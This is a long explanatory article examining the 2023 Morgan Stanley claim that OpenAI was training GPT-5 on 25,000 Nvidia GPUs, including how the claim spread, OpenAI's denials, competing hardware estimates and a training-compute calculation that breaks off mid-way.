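# The 2023 Morgan Stanley claim that GPT-5 was training on 25,000 Nvidia GPUs

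## What Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote in February 2023

In February 2023, analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley wrote to clients that they thought OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training a model named GPT-5 on 25,000 Nvidia graphics processors. OpenAI had not announced GPT-5, and GPT-4 was still a month from release. People repeated the claim online for two months, while OpenAI said in March and again in April that it was not training GPT-5. OpenAI did not release a model named GPT-5 until August 2025.

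### GPUs, training and inference

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Video games created the first large market for GPUs. AI models also run on them because neural networks mostly use multiplications that can be done at the same time. By 2023 Nvidia was the dominant supplier of AI chips, as Fortune (2023) reported. Its data-centre GPUs included the A100, released in 2020, and its faster, more expensive successor, the H100, released in 2022.

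AI developers need GPUs for training and inference. In training, software feeds a model text, compares its predictions with what comes next, and adjusts billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters) to reduce the error. Training a large model keeps thousands of linked GPUs busy for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. It continues for as long as the product is available, and its cost grows with every question. A chipmaker's sales for training therefore depend on how many developers build large models and how large those models are, while its sales for inference depend on how many people use them and how much computing each answer takes.

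OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, put its active users in January at more than 100 million. In the week of the Morgan Stanley note, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, running on an OpenAI model that it described as more powerful than ChatGPT, without giving a version number. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022 but was not released to the public until 14 March 2023, according to Alan D. Thompson's *GPT-5* (2026), a running log of news about OpenAI's models. In early February, an outsider could see that OpenAI had something newer than ChatGPT but had no good way of telling what it was.

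### A note about Nvidia's revenue

A research note is a short report that a bank's analysts send to investor clients, usually without publishing it. The GPT-5 sentence reached the public through a news item on the financial site Investing.com on 10 February 2023. *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity* (Boughedda, 2023) reported that the analysts agreed chatbots were good for Nvidia but complained that several reports had misjudged how much the company would earn directly, "in particular the revenue from Chat GPT inference."

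Other banks had published large forecasts. In January, Citigroup estimated that growth in ChatGPT's use could bring Nvidia $3 billion to $11 billion in sales over twelve months, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Win Big From ChatGPT Hype, Predicts Wall Street*. Citigroup's analyst, Atif Malik, had projected the number of words ChatGPT would generate and multiplied it by the revenue he assumed Nvidia would earn per word. The top of that range was about two-fifths of Nvidia's annual revenue, then around $27 billion. There is no record of the Morgan Stanley analysts naming Citigroup, but they were disputing forecasts of this kind.

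The analysts used GPT-5 to support that argument. "We think that GPT 5 is currently being trained on 25k GPUs", they wrote, valuing the Nvidia hardware at "$225 mm or so". They added that inference costs were probably much lower than some circulating figures, and that cutting them further would be critical to the debate over whether search engines could afford to answer queries with a language model. The estimate gave investors a reason to temper their expectations for Nvidia, since it implied that even the next flagship model of the most prominent AI company needed chips worth less than one per cent of Nvidia's yearly revenue.

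In keeping with that tone, Morgan Stanley rated Nvidia Equal-Weight, meaning that it expected the share to do about as well as its peers, and set a price target of $175. The average target among analysts in January had been $200.68. In the same news item, Boughedda reported that Jefferies had raised its target from $225 to $275. In March, Morgan Stanley's analyst Joseph Moore upgraded Nvidia to Overweight with a target of $304, Saleem reported in *NVIDIA Upgraded by Morgan Stanley*. Even then Moore stressed training, which he expected to grow three- to fivefold in five years "even with a relatively fixed number of model developers".

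### Nine thousand dollars per GPU

The news item did not specify which GPU the analysts meant, but any guess can be checked against their figures, which work out to $9,000 per GPU ($225 million divided by 25,000).

A price of $9,000 per GPU is close to that of an A100 and far below that of an H100. In the same period, Tom's Hardware gave $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100, depending on configuration, and more than $32,000 for an H100. ServeTheHome's *ChatGPT Hardware a Look at 8x NVIDIA A100 Powering the Tool* also listed A100s at $10,000 and up. Fortune found an H100 at an online retailer for $30,000 that June. The $9,000 figure is a tenth below the lowest of these A100 prices, about the discount one would expect on a very large order, and Tom's Hardware also thought Nvidia would probably give OpenAI a discount. At $30,000 each, 25,000 H100s would have cost $750 million.

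The dates also make it very hard to believe that 25,000 H100s were already at work in early February. On 21 March 2023, almost six weeks after the report of the note, NVIDIA (2023) announced that Oracle's cloud service had H100s in limited availability and that Amazon's were forthcoming, and it listed OpenAI among the companies that would use the chip. The type of chip affects how much computing power the claim implies. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a survey of the GPU market, estimates that an H100 trains models about 2.3 times as fast as an A100, so 25,000 A100s would do the work of roughly 11,000 H100s.

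The analysts most likely calculated the $225 million by multiplying a number of GPUs by a price, so it should not count as separate evidence for the 25,000 figure. It is the purchase price of machines that remain in use for years, not the cost of training a model. At the $1 per GPU-hour that Patel and Ahmad assumed for A100s, running 25,000 of them for ninety days would cost $54 million.

### The longer text of the note

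A Twitter user named David Tayar posted an image of part of the note on 13 February and the rest on 20 February, and Thompson reproduces long extracts. The sentence about 25,000 GPUs matches the one Boughedda had quoted word for word, so both evidently come from the same note. Thompson lists it under 13 February, the date of the first post.

In the extracts, the analysts wrote that the GPUs were "mostly A100s". Microsoft had announced in 2020 that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI with 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. The analysts believed that Microsoft had since expanded it substantially, and that OpenAI was using it to train GPT-5 in a run that would take "multiple months".

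They then qualified the $225 million. GPT-5 was not the only use of the hardware, they wrote: OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 on "many of the same GPUs". This makes the note more deflating for Nvidia than the single famous sentence suggests, because much of the $225 million was money that Nvidia had already earned. It also means that the analysts were describing one growing cluster that OpenAI used for model after model. They never suggested that OpenAI had bought 25,000 new chips for GPT-5. (They wrote "many" of the GPUs, which leaves open whether it was more than half.)

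Some of the details are doubtful. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on 28 May of that year, so GPT-3 was almost certainly trained on an older generation of chips. If most of the 25,000 GPUs were A100s, at most a minority of them could have been used to train GPT-3. The analysts also wrote that GPT-5 "will be trained" in the Microsoft facility, but in the next sentence that it "is being trained" there. This could easily be a slip made in haste, but OpenAI would later dispute whether the run had started.

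The extracts end with a wider estimate: "IF" (the analysts' capitals) the training hardware for GPT-5 came to $225 million of Nvidia products, the overall hardware investment would be close to $1 billion, or about $40,000 per GPU. Nvidia's complete server with eight A100s sold for $199,000, according to Tom's Hardware, or just under $25,000 per GPU, so the analysts must have allowed generously for networking, storage and other equipment. They concluded that few companies would spend so much lightly and that the number of large language models in development would stay relatively small, although they saw projects of similar scale at every large cloud company and at several startups.

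### Other estimates from the same weeks

Several outside parties besides Morgan Stanley guessed at OpenAI's hardware. Patel and Ahmad, of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, published their figure on 9 February, the day before Morgan Stanley's note was reported. UBS's estimate appeared in Fierce Electronics' *ChatGPT runs 10K Nvidia training GPUs with potential for thousands more*, and Saleem reported one from the bank KeyBanc. The market research firm TrendForce (2023) gave two figures on 1 March. These similar totals do not all count the same thing.

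| Estimate | GPUs | Work they do |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, in Boughedda | 25,000 | Training GPT-5 |
| SemiAnalysis, by Patel and Ahmad | 28,936 | Inference for ChatGPT |
| UBS, in Fierce Electronics | 10,000 | Training ChatGPT's model |
| KeyBanc, in Saleem | about 10,000 | Unclear: ChatGPT is "using" them |
| TrendForce, for 2020 | about 20,000 | Training the GPT model |
| TrendForce, projected | above 30,000 | Commercial service, so mainly inference |

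The SemiAnalysis estimate is the closest to Morgan Stanley's, but only by coincidence. Patel and Ahmad started from the number of users. They assumed that 13 million people a day each received 15 responses from a model with 175 billion parameters, running on GPUs that sat idle half the time. They calculated that this would take 3,617 servers of eight A100s each, or 28,936 GPUs, and cost $694,444 a day, or 0.36 cents per query. Theirs is the only estimate of the group that an outsider could rework, because they listed their assumptions. They also invited readers to challenge them.

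At Morgan Stanley's price of $9,000, the 28,936 GPUs for inference would have cost about $260 million, slightly more than the training cluster and far below Citigroup's billions. Estimates for inference become huge only through extrapolation. Patel and Ahmad calculated that putting the ChatGPT of the day into every Google search would take 4.1 million A100s and more than $100 billion in servers and networking, but immediately added that this would never happen.

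The estimates of 10,000 GPUs probably come from the supercomputer that Microsoft announced in 2020, which had that many. Neither UBS nor KeyBanc is on record as giving another basis for the figure. KeyBanc valued the GPUs at about $100 million, or $10,000 each, which again fits the A100. The UBS analyst, Timothy Arcuri, did distinguish training from inference. He said that 10,000 GPUs had trained the model, and that the outages users were then experiencing suggested OpenAI needed more for inference.

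TrendForce's figure for 2020 is the hardest to accept because it is twice the number of GPUs in the machine Microsoft had announced for OpenAI that year. TrendForce counted in A100s, but that doesn't explain the difference, since converting older, slower chips into A100s would lower the count. Agreement among these numbers on a range of 10,000 to 30,000 is weak support for any one of them, because some are based on the same announcement and others measure a different activity.

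### What the analysts had to go on

The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported that the bank had used Nvidia's financial data on graphics card sales to claim that GPT-5's training had begun. In the extracts, however, the analysts do not mention sales data in connection with the 25,000-GPU figure. They introduce it with "From our conversation" and do not identify the other party.

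The analysts' own wording deserves more weight than a summary written two months later, and sales data would have been poor evidence anyway. Nvidia's data-centre business was taking in more than $3.6 billion a quarter, so the $225 million was about six per cent of one quarter's revenue, and according to the analysts, OpenAI's cluster had grown over several years. No one could have told from total sales which customer's chips were training which model. Talking to people in the industry, however, was a normal way for analysts to learn about OpenAI at the time. In the same news item, Jefferies attributed its higher price target to a call with an expert on ChatGPT and AI systems.

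A conversation can be better evidence than a calculation, or much worse, depending on who was talking. Someone who supplied or ran the hardware might know the cluster's size quite accurately but have only a vague idea of what OpenAI was running on it. The analysts wrote "we think" about both, without indicating whether they were more confident of one. They also had little reason to find out what the GPUs were training, because they were writing about how many chips Nvidia could sell, and that didn't depend on whether the 25,000 GPUs were training GPT-5, another model, or several smaller ones.

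## How the claim was repeated between February and April 2023

Boughedda's news item of 10 February reported the claim carefully. It was about Nvidia's prospects, on a day when the company's shares had fallen more than 5 per cent, and it mentioned GPT-5 only in a quotation from the analysts that kept their words "We think". People who repeated the claim from the news item alone did not have the remarks about A100s and GPT-4 in the longer text that David Tayar posted on Twitter.

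### Wccftech and the "current model of ChatGPT"

The hardware news site Wccftech repeated the claim before Nvidia reported its quarterly results on 22 February. In *NVIDIA GPU Demand To Exceed Supply As Green Team Bets On ChatGPT*, Mujtaba credited Investing.com and quoted the analysts accurately. Just above the quotation, however, Mujtaba wrote that the 25,000 GPUs were training "the current model of ChatGPT". This suggested that OpenAI was using them for the chatbot already on the market, although the quotation referred to GPT-5. Mujtaba did not explain the discrepancy.

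The confusion is understandable, because GPT-4 was not yet out, ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and a writer covering graphics cards had little reason to know which version number belonged to which model. But the error turned a rumour about an unannounced model into an apparent fact about a familiar product.

Mujtaba also compared the 25,000 GPUs with the 10,000 that had supposedly trained ChatGPT's "beta". The 10,000 figure was the UBS estimate, which Mujtaba took from Fierce Electronics and presented as fact. The comparison combined two banks' guesses about two different models, making it seem that one product's training hardware had grown to two and a half times its size within months.

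Such growth fit the article's argument that AI companies would buy so many GPUs that Nvidia might run short and leave fewer for gamers. The Morgan Stanley analysts had used the same number to argue that investors were expecting too much from ChatGPT. Mujtaba quoted their remark about lower inference costs but drew no conclusion from it.

### Forum readers and a YouTube video

Some readers treated the note as technical evidence. In an online forum discussion of how much computing had gone into GPT-4, one commenter averaged the 10,000 GPUs of Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer and the 25,000 in the note to get 17,500, and concluded that OpenAI could well have trained GPT-4 on more than 15,000. The commenter must have seen the longer text, because the news item does not mention GPT-4. But the commenter said the analysts had implied that "most" of the GPUs had been used for GPT-4, when the analysts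 had written "many".

A midpoint is a crude guess, and it is probably too low if the cluster grew steadily. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about 27 months into the 33 months between Microsoft's announcement and the note. Steady growth from 10,000 to 25,000 GPUs would have reached roughly 22,000 by then. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the growth had been steady, and the calculation depended on the analysts being right about the 25,000.

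In early March, shortly before GPT-4's release, the narrator of the YouTube video *GPT 5 is All About Data* described spending several hours trying to verify a "potential leak about GPT-5". We can tell from the figure of 25,000 GPUs that this was the Morgan Stanley note. The narrator could not confirm the claim, observed that reputable sources were now quoting it, and told viewers that the video's research did not rely on it. Most people who repeated the claim did less checking. But the word "leak" made the note seem more authoritative than it was, because it implied inside knowledge, and the analysts were outsiders giving an opinion.

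The narrator thought the scale "does seem right" because the website TechRadar had reported that ChatGPT was trained on 10,000 GPUs. That figure probably came from UBS's estimate or the 2020 supercomputer behind it, so it gave little independent support. The narrator also suggested that Microsoft might have H100s by then, although the longer text of the note specified mostly A100s. Most of the video was about how much high-quality text remained for training GPT-5, and the narrator treated a release later in 2023 as a real possibility.

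After GPT-4 came out, another forum commenter questioned whether the model in training was GPT-5. The commenter had noticed that ChatGPT now correctly answered questions it had got wrong a week before, and wondered whether OpenAI was still training GPT-4 and periodically releasing newer versions. In that case, the 25,000 GPUs might be training GPT-4. The commenter knew of no source except Morgan Stanley for the claim that GPT-5 was in training.

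The improved answers were weak evidence for this theory, because a developer can correct such mistakes with a little extra training on a small fraction of 25,000 GPUs. The commenter's other point was stronger. More than a month after the note, someone following the subject closely could trace the claim to only one source, however many places had repeated it.

### Siqi Chen's tweet

A second rumour about GPT-5, apparently independent of the first, appeared on 27 March. Siqi Chen, chief executive of the finance-software company Runway Financial, tweeted as blader (2023), "i have been told that gpt5 is scheduled to complete training this december". Chen added that OpenAI expected the model to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any intellectual task that a person can.

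Chen did not name the informant and mentioned neither Morgan Stanley nor a GPU count. The tweet also did not confirm the note, because a run due to end in December might or might not have started by March. If it had been under way since early February, it would have lasted at least ten months, which is long even for the "multiple months" the analysts expected.

In the same thread Chen corrected the part about AGI, saying it was not "a consensus belief within openai", although some people there held it. The archived copy of the thread shows 2,712 likes for the original tweet and 136 for the correction. When a reply pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not seem to expect AGI from GPT-5, Chen answered that "we get there for some reasonable definition of it". The prediction therefore depended on how AGI was defined. The original tweet had already joked that people would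 argue over whether GPT-5 was AGI, "which means it will".

The technology press took up the tweet within days. Digital Trends' *GPT-5 could soon change the world in one incredible way* (2023) correctly gave the December date as the end of training. The article said this was the first the site had heard about GPT-5's timing, so the site had evidently missed the Morgan Stanley claim, which was by then more than six weeks old. It also explained that an AI with AGI "could be indistinguishable from a human in its capabilities". Chen had not used that phrase, but several other outlets based their stories on it.

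Most of these stories reported the end of training as a release. BGR's opening lines described GPT-5 as "reportedly due this winter", although the article quoted Chen correctly further down. TweakTown's *Next-gen ChatGPT sounds scary* cited BGR, referred to "leaks", and said the model was expected to be ready towards the end of 2023. Inquirer Technology's *GPT-5 Might Think Like A Human* (2023), published on 31 March, said Chen had tweeted that GPT-5 might launch in December. Tom's Guide's *No, ChatGPT did not pass the Turing test* (2023) made the same change, although it reproduced the tweet directly underneath.

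OpenAI spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it. With the same interval, a model that finished training in December 2023 would have come out around July 2024.

The part about AGI also lost its qualifications. According to gHacks' *GPT-5 Expected this Year, Could Make ChatGPT Indistinguishable from a Human*, Chen claimed that GPT-5 "will achieve" AGI by the end of the year. Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* (2023), from early April, was more thorough. Its reporter included Chen's correction and asked OpenAI for comment, but got no immediate reply. However, the article also called Chen "a tech insider and expert", a description few readers could have judged. Chen had worked in growth at the delivery company Postmates and sat on the board of a virtual-reality firm, and the article mentioned no position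 at OpenAI or in AI research.

Digital Trends and BGR also wrote that OpenAI expected to release an intermediate model, GPT-4.5, in September or October 2023. Digital Trends presented the date as the company's official prediction and put it in quotation marks. OpenAI did not release GPT-4.5 until February 2025.

### The pause letter

The idea that GPT-5 was already in training next appeared in an open letter with much more prominent backers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter in late March, asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. WIRED's article *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk among the signatories. In the version it quoted, the request covered systems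 more powerful than GPT-4 "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)".

This was a stronger statement than the analysts had made. They had written "we think", and even Chen had written "i have been told". The letter mentioned GPT-5's training in a parenthesis, as common knowledge, and gave no source, number of GPUs or date.

The phrase soon disappeared from the letter. Stein-Perlman (2023) reproduced the request with nothing after "GPT-4" in *FLI open letter*, a forum post time-stamped 04:04 on 29 March. WIRED updated its story at 10.40 that evening, New York time, to say that an earlier draft of the letter "contained an error". It did not specify the error, but the same update added a comment from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company was not currently training GPT-5. The error was almost certainly the parenthesis, which is also the obvious difference between the two versions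 of the request. However, an archived copy of the updated story still quotes the parenthesis as part of the letter.

A draft probably reached the press because the letter was released early. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had shared the embargoed letter on social media too soon, and that some had maliciously added false signatures before it was ready to publish widely. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi also linked the problems with signatures to the slightly early release. Journalists who receive a text under embargo often write their stories before it is published, so they can easily miss a late correction.

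No known source gives the basis for the letter's statement that GPT-5 was in training. According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories had no part in the wording, as they first learned of the letter when asked to sign. The institute's answers, published on 31 March, cover who wrote the letter, what "more powerful than GPT-4" should mean and why some signatures were false, but do not mention the GPT-5 phrase.

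The Morgan Stanley note is an obvious possible source, since it was the only one the forum commenter could find for the claim, but there is no evidence that any of the letter's authors had read it. Chen's tweet is less likely, because it appeared about two days before Stein-Perlman's copy of the letter, and the authors had probably finished a draft before the tweet if they were to collect hundreds of signatures by 29 March. They might equally have heard something privately, or assumed that a company that had just released GPT-4 would be training its successor.

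Coverage of the letter still mentioned GPT-5 after the phrase was removed. Digital Trends ran a separate story headlined *Tech leaders call for pause of GPT-4.5, GPT-5 development*, and its writer added to the earlier article on Chen that Musk and more than a thousand others had signed a petition against further versions of GPT, "including GPT-4.5 and GPT-5". The letter's final request named neither model, though it would have applied to both if they turned out more powerful than GPT-4. Readers of this coverage could easily have inferred that OpenAI was already building both models.

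### "Prior reports" in April

When Altman publicly denied in mid-April that OpenAI was training GPT-5, journalists could compare his denial with several earlier stories. Digital Trends' *'No plans' for GPT-5 training in the immediate future* referred to "prior reports" that GPT-5's development was already under way, without naming any. The phrase could have meant the note, Chen's tweet, the draft letter or all of them, although only the note and the draft had described the training as under way. "Development" is also broader than "training", since a company can collect data and run small experiments for a future model long before it starts the main run. The Decoder's report of 14 April did name Morgan Stanley.

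After Altman's denial, a forecaster writing on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site weighed the Morgan Stanley note against OpenAI's statements. The forecaster saw "almost no chance" that GPT-5 would come out in 2023, citing the long gaps between earlier models and the seven months OpenAI had needed to prepare GPT-4 for release. The forecaster also wrote that Morgan Stanley's claim "largely seems to be a fluke", partly because the bank had made it before OpenAI announced GPT-4.

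The argument about the release date was sound, but the order of events is only weak evidence against the note. The forecaster had pointed out in the same comment that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so OpenAI would have had almost six months by early February to start on another model, whether or not GPT-4 had been released. OpenAI's denial, which the forecaster saw no reason to question, was a better reason to doubt the note.

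## OpenAI's statements that it was not training GPT-5

Between 29 March and 7 June 2023, OpenAI said four times that it was not training GPT-5. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, made the first statement, and Altman made the other three. Altman was more specific about the future each time. Neither is on record as mentioning Morgan Stanley or a number of GPUs.

### Hannah Wong's comment to WIRED

WIRED added Wong's denial to *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* on the evening of 29 March, when it corrected the text of the pause letter. It paraphrased Wong as saying that OpenAI was not currently training GPT-5, so there is no record of the exact words.

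The comment applied only to the time it was made. It was also easy to miss because WIRED placed it in the middle of a story that many people had already read, which may be why the press treated Altman's similar remark two weeks later as news.

### Altman at MIT

On 13 April, Altman spoke by video link to an event on AI in business at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Lex Fridman, an AI researcher at MIT, asked him about the pause letter, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. Altman said that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5 "right now". "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, calling the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reports the same statement with a word or two changed.

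Altman was therefore correcting a phrase that the Future of Life Institute had already removed. Reporters quoted no remarks about Morgan Stanley from the event, and The Decoder, not Altman, pointed out the conflict with the bank's note. Some outlets still presented his answer as a response to rumours in general. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, for example, headlined its story *Sam Altman disputes reports that GPT-5 is being trained* (2023).

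People broadened the denial as they repeated it, much as they had the original claim. Altman had said only that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. The Verge's *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5* (2023) also described OpenAI as not "developing" the model, and a Twitter user who posted about the exchange wrote that there was "no gpt5 in the works". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023), OpenAI was not training "a new version of GPT-4", which would rule out a GPT-4.5 as well. But Altman had told the same audience that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out.

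### Altman in the Senate

Altman repeated the denial under oath before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether Altman would pause any further development for six months or longer. Altman replied, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," and added, "We don't have plans to do it in the next 6 months."

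Altman expected OpenAI to hold off on GPT-5 through mid-November, six months after the hearing and about seven weeks after the letter's minimum pause would have ended. But he told the senators that the letter's approach was wrong. He objected to "a calendar-clock pause" and wanted models to pass audits and safety tests before training.

Altman also said that OpenAI saw nothing "that would stop us from training the next model", so the company was probably not waiting because it thought the training itself was too dangerous. Having no plans in May also did not commit OpenAI to holding off in August.

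### Altman in New Delhi

Altman gave a fuller account on 7 June at an Economic Times event in New Delhi. Business Standard's *OpenAI not training GPT-5 for now, will take a lot of time* (2023) reported that OpenAI was working on "the new ideas that we think we need for it" but was "nowhere close to the start". Altman also wanted more safety audits first. Boxmining's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Discusses AI's Impact on Jobs During India Visit*, a weaker source, adds that Altman denied the pause letter had caused any delay, which is consistent with the Senate testimony.

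The New Delhi statement is the most useful for judging a claim about February. The earlier denials were in the present tense, and even Wong's came 47 days after the press report of the Morgan Stanley note. OpenAI could therefore have started training GPT-5 in the winter and abandoned the run before 29 March, but a run lasting the "multiple months" that the analysts expected would probably still have been going. It is also hard to see why OpenAI would have used 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-5 in February if in June it still lacked ideas it thought the model needed.

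### The limits of the wording

Research on a large model starts well before its main training run, and Altman's remark about new ideas confirms that OpenAI was doing such research for GPT-5. None of the denials rules out small test runs, and people could reasonably disagree about how large a test must be to count as training the model.

The phrase "what will be GPT-5" identifies a model by a name OpenAI would give it later, and a developer can wait to see how good a model is before choosing its number. OpenAI could therefore have been training a large new model in the spring of 2023 without contradicting any of the four statements, as long as nobody there expected to call it GPT-5. The Verge noted at the time that OpenAI might release a GPT-4.5 first, as it had released GPT-3.5 before GPT-4.

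OpenAI could have made a broader denial. The final version of the letter asked laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name. There is no record of Wong or Altman saying that spring that OpenAI was not training such a system. Altman's answers at MIT and in the Senate were also narrower than the questions. Fridman had asked about the letter as a whole, and Hawley about "any further development".

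Altman may simply have thought that denying GPT-5 was enough to answer the point. The draft letter had named GPT-5, and moments before Altman spoke, another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, told Hawley that it concerned only "systems like GPT-5". Still, Altman's answer was less informative than it seemed for anyone worried about powerful new models in general.

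Altman did not explain what the "other things on top of GPT-4" were, as BigDATAwire noted. The Decoder thought he probably meant plugins, announced in March, which let GPT-4 browse the web and run code. At the Senate hearing, Marcus gave an example of the safety issues. He said that a few weeks after plugins appeared, someone had built Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave AI systems access to source code and the internet, and that this frightened him. Plugins connect a finished model to other software, so they would hardly have needed a training run on 25,000 GPUs. But SiliconANGLE pointed out that Altman had not said OpenAI was pausing work on other neural networks, and the company also built models that generated images and transcribed speech.

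OpenAI also did not address the size of the cluster in its denials. It had withheld details of GPT-4's hardware and training compute from that model's technical report, citing competition and safety.

### Version numbers and giant models

The Verge argued that Altman's denial was "not a particularly meaningful statement" because of what its writer called the fallacy of version numbers, the assumption that a higher number means a definite, steady improvement. Phone makers encourage this assumption, but the numbers are mostly marketing. OpenAI could make GPT-4 considerably more capable by connecting it to other tools, and rivals were building similar systems. The writer concluded that people concerned about safety should look at what AI systems can do.

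This is a good objection to treating the denial as reassurance, but it is weaker against treating the denial as evidence about the Morgan Stanley note. OpenAI had not chosen its whole version numbers arbitrarily, since GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. When Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, people in the field would have understood that no run intended to produce a comparable advance on GPT-4 was in progress. The analysts had also named GPT-5 specifically, so the denial does answer that part of their claim.

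At the same MIT event, Altman said the industry was at "the end of the era" of giant models and would "make them better in other ways". He was talking about the number of parameters, so the remark doesn't show that OpenAI had no use for a huge new training run. The Decoder's *Large language models* reported that Altman compared the race for more parameters to chipmakers' old race for higher clock speeds, which stopped being a good guide to a chip's performance. Altman also said parameter counts might keep growing and several smaller models might work together.

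A model with fewer parameters can need just as much computing to train. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of one:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A developer who halves a model's parameters and doubles its training text needs the same total computation, and so the same number of GPUs to finish in a given time. Altman's remark about model size is therefore poor evidence against a 25,000-GPU run. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, relayed a suggestion that cost was behind the remark, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million. Cost would be a reason to economise on training as a whole, but Altman's stated reason was that capability mattered more than parameter count.

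### How far to trust OpenAI

OpenAI knew what it was training, whereas the analysts were relying at best on what an unnamed person said in a conversation. OpenAI's word should count for much more than theirs on whether a GPT-5 run was under way, unless there is good reason to think it was lying.

It did have motives to play down its plans. Well-known researchers were asking it to stop, and Italy's privacy regulator had given it until the end of April to comply with European data-protection law. It had just released GPT-4 and had little to gain by telling customers that a replacement was on the way, or by telling Google how far along it was. (Altman told the senators that he held no equity in OpenAI, which removes one personal motive but none of the company's.)

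However, silence or an evasive answer could have served these motives. A lie would have been risky because many employees would have known it was false. The risk was greatest in the Senate, where knowingly making a false statement is a federal crime. Altman's testimony was also more specific than his remark at MIT, giving a period of six months instead of "some time". Someone trying to mislead the senators would have had good reason to stay vague.

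Altman was under oath, but not everything he said was exact. Earlier in the same hearing, he said that the current version of GPT-4 "ended training in 2021". He evidently meant that the text it had learned from stopped in 2021, since its training ended in 2022. The slip was harmless, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of his GPT-5 answer, either to find a loophole or to rule one out.

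Gizmodo gave two reasons to be sceptical of Altman. First, he had promised continued transparency when he spoke at MIT, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. This is a fair criticism, but withholding information is different from giving false information. Second, Altman had admitted that OpenAI often had to change its mind in the light of new data. He was defending the early release of imperfect products, however, and a chief executive doesn't need new data to know whether a training run is in progress.

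The four statements, made over ten weeks, agree with one another. Because they all come from OpenAI, their agreement is more a sign of consistency than independent support.

### How forecasters responded

Forecasters mostly believed OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), part of a regular blog series on prediction markets, noted that a forecast about GPT-5 on the betting site Manifold had dropped when Altman made the MIT statement.

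Ctsats, the forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site who called the Morgan Stanley claim a fluke, relied on both Wong's comment and Altman's. Ctsats put the chance of a GPT-5 release by the end of 2023 at 1 per cent, and offered the bank's note as the evidence against that forecast, under the heading "Why might you be wrong?" The programme, then called INFER, summarised its users' predictions in a post titled *GPT-5*. The crowd as a whole put the chance at 4 per cent.

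Those percentages are weak evidence of whether forecasters believed the note, because a forecaster could have accepted all of it and still thought a 2023 release unlikely. Suppose OpenAI had started training GPT-5 in early February, finished in three months and then spent seven months testing it, as it had with GPT-4. The release would have come in December, and a short delay could have pushed it into 2024.

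The user H559 (2023) had asked on the forecasting site Metaculus when OpenAI would announce GPT-5, without setting such a deadline. When ctsats checked the question after the MIT event, the median forecast was September 2024, with a one-in-four chance of an announcement by March 2024. The question resolved on 7 August 2025, about eleven months later than forecasters had expected even after OpenAI's denials.

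## Later evidence on what OpenAI was training, and on how many GPUs

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5, reporters and researchers had published a good deal about the company's earlier training runs. Most of this information came from unnamed insiders and outside estimates, and a little came from OpenAI's own staff. It supports the analysts' figure of 25,000 GPUs much better than their claim that the model being trained was GPT-5.

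### The GPUs that trained GPT-4

OpenAI has never disclosed how many GPUs it used for GPT-4. The best-known estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which had estimated ChatGPT's inference costs in February 2023. On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) said in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that they had gathered information about the model "from many sources". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the material as leaked data and puts the estimate at about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. Morgan Stanley had also given a figure of 25,000 GPUs, mostly A100s, but for GPT-5.

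SemiAnalysis put the total computation at about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which anyone can check against the hardware. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion FLOPs a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers normally use for training. In practice it achieves much less, partly because chips wait for data from one another and partly because failures send the run back to its last saved copy. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked details, puts the share achieved at 32 to 36 per cent. At 34 per cent for 95 days, or about 8.2 million seconds, the sum is:

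25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second) × 0.34 × (8.2 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

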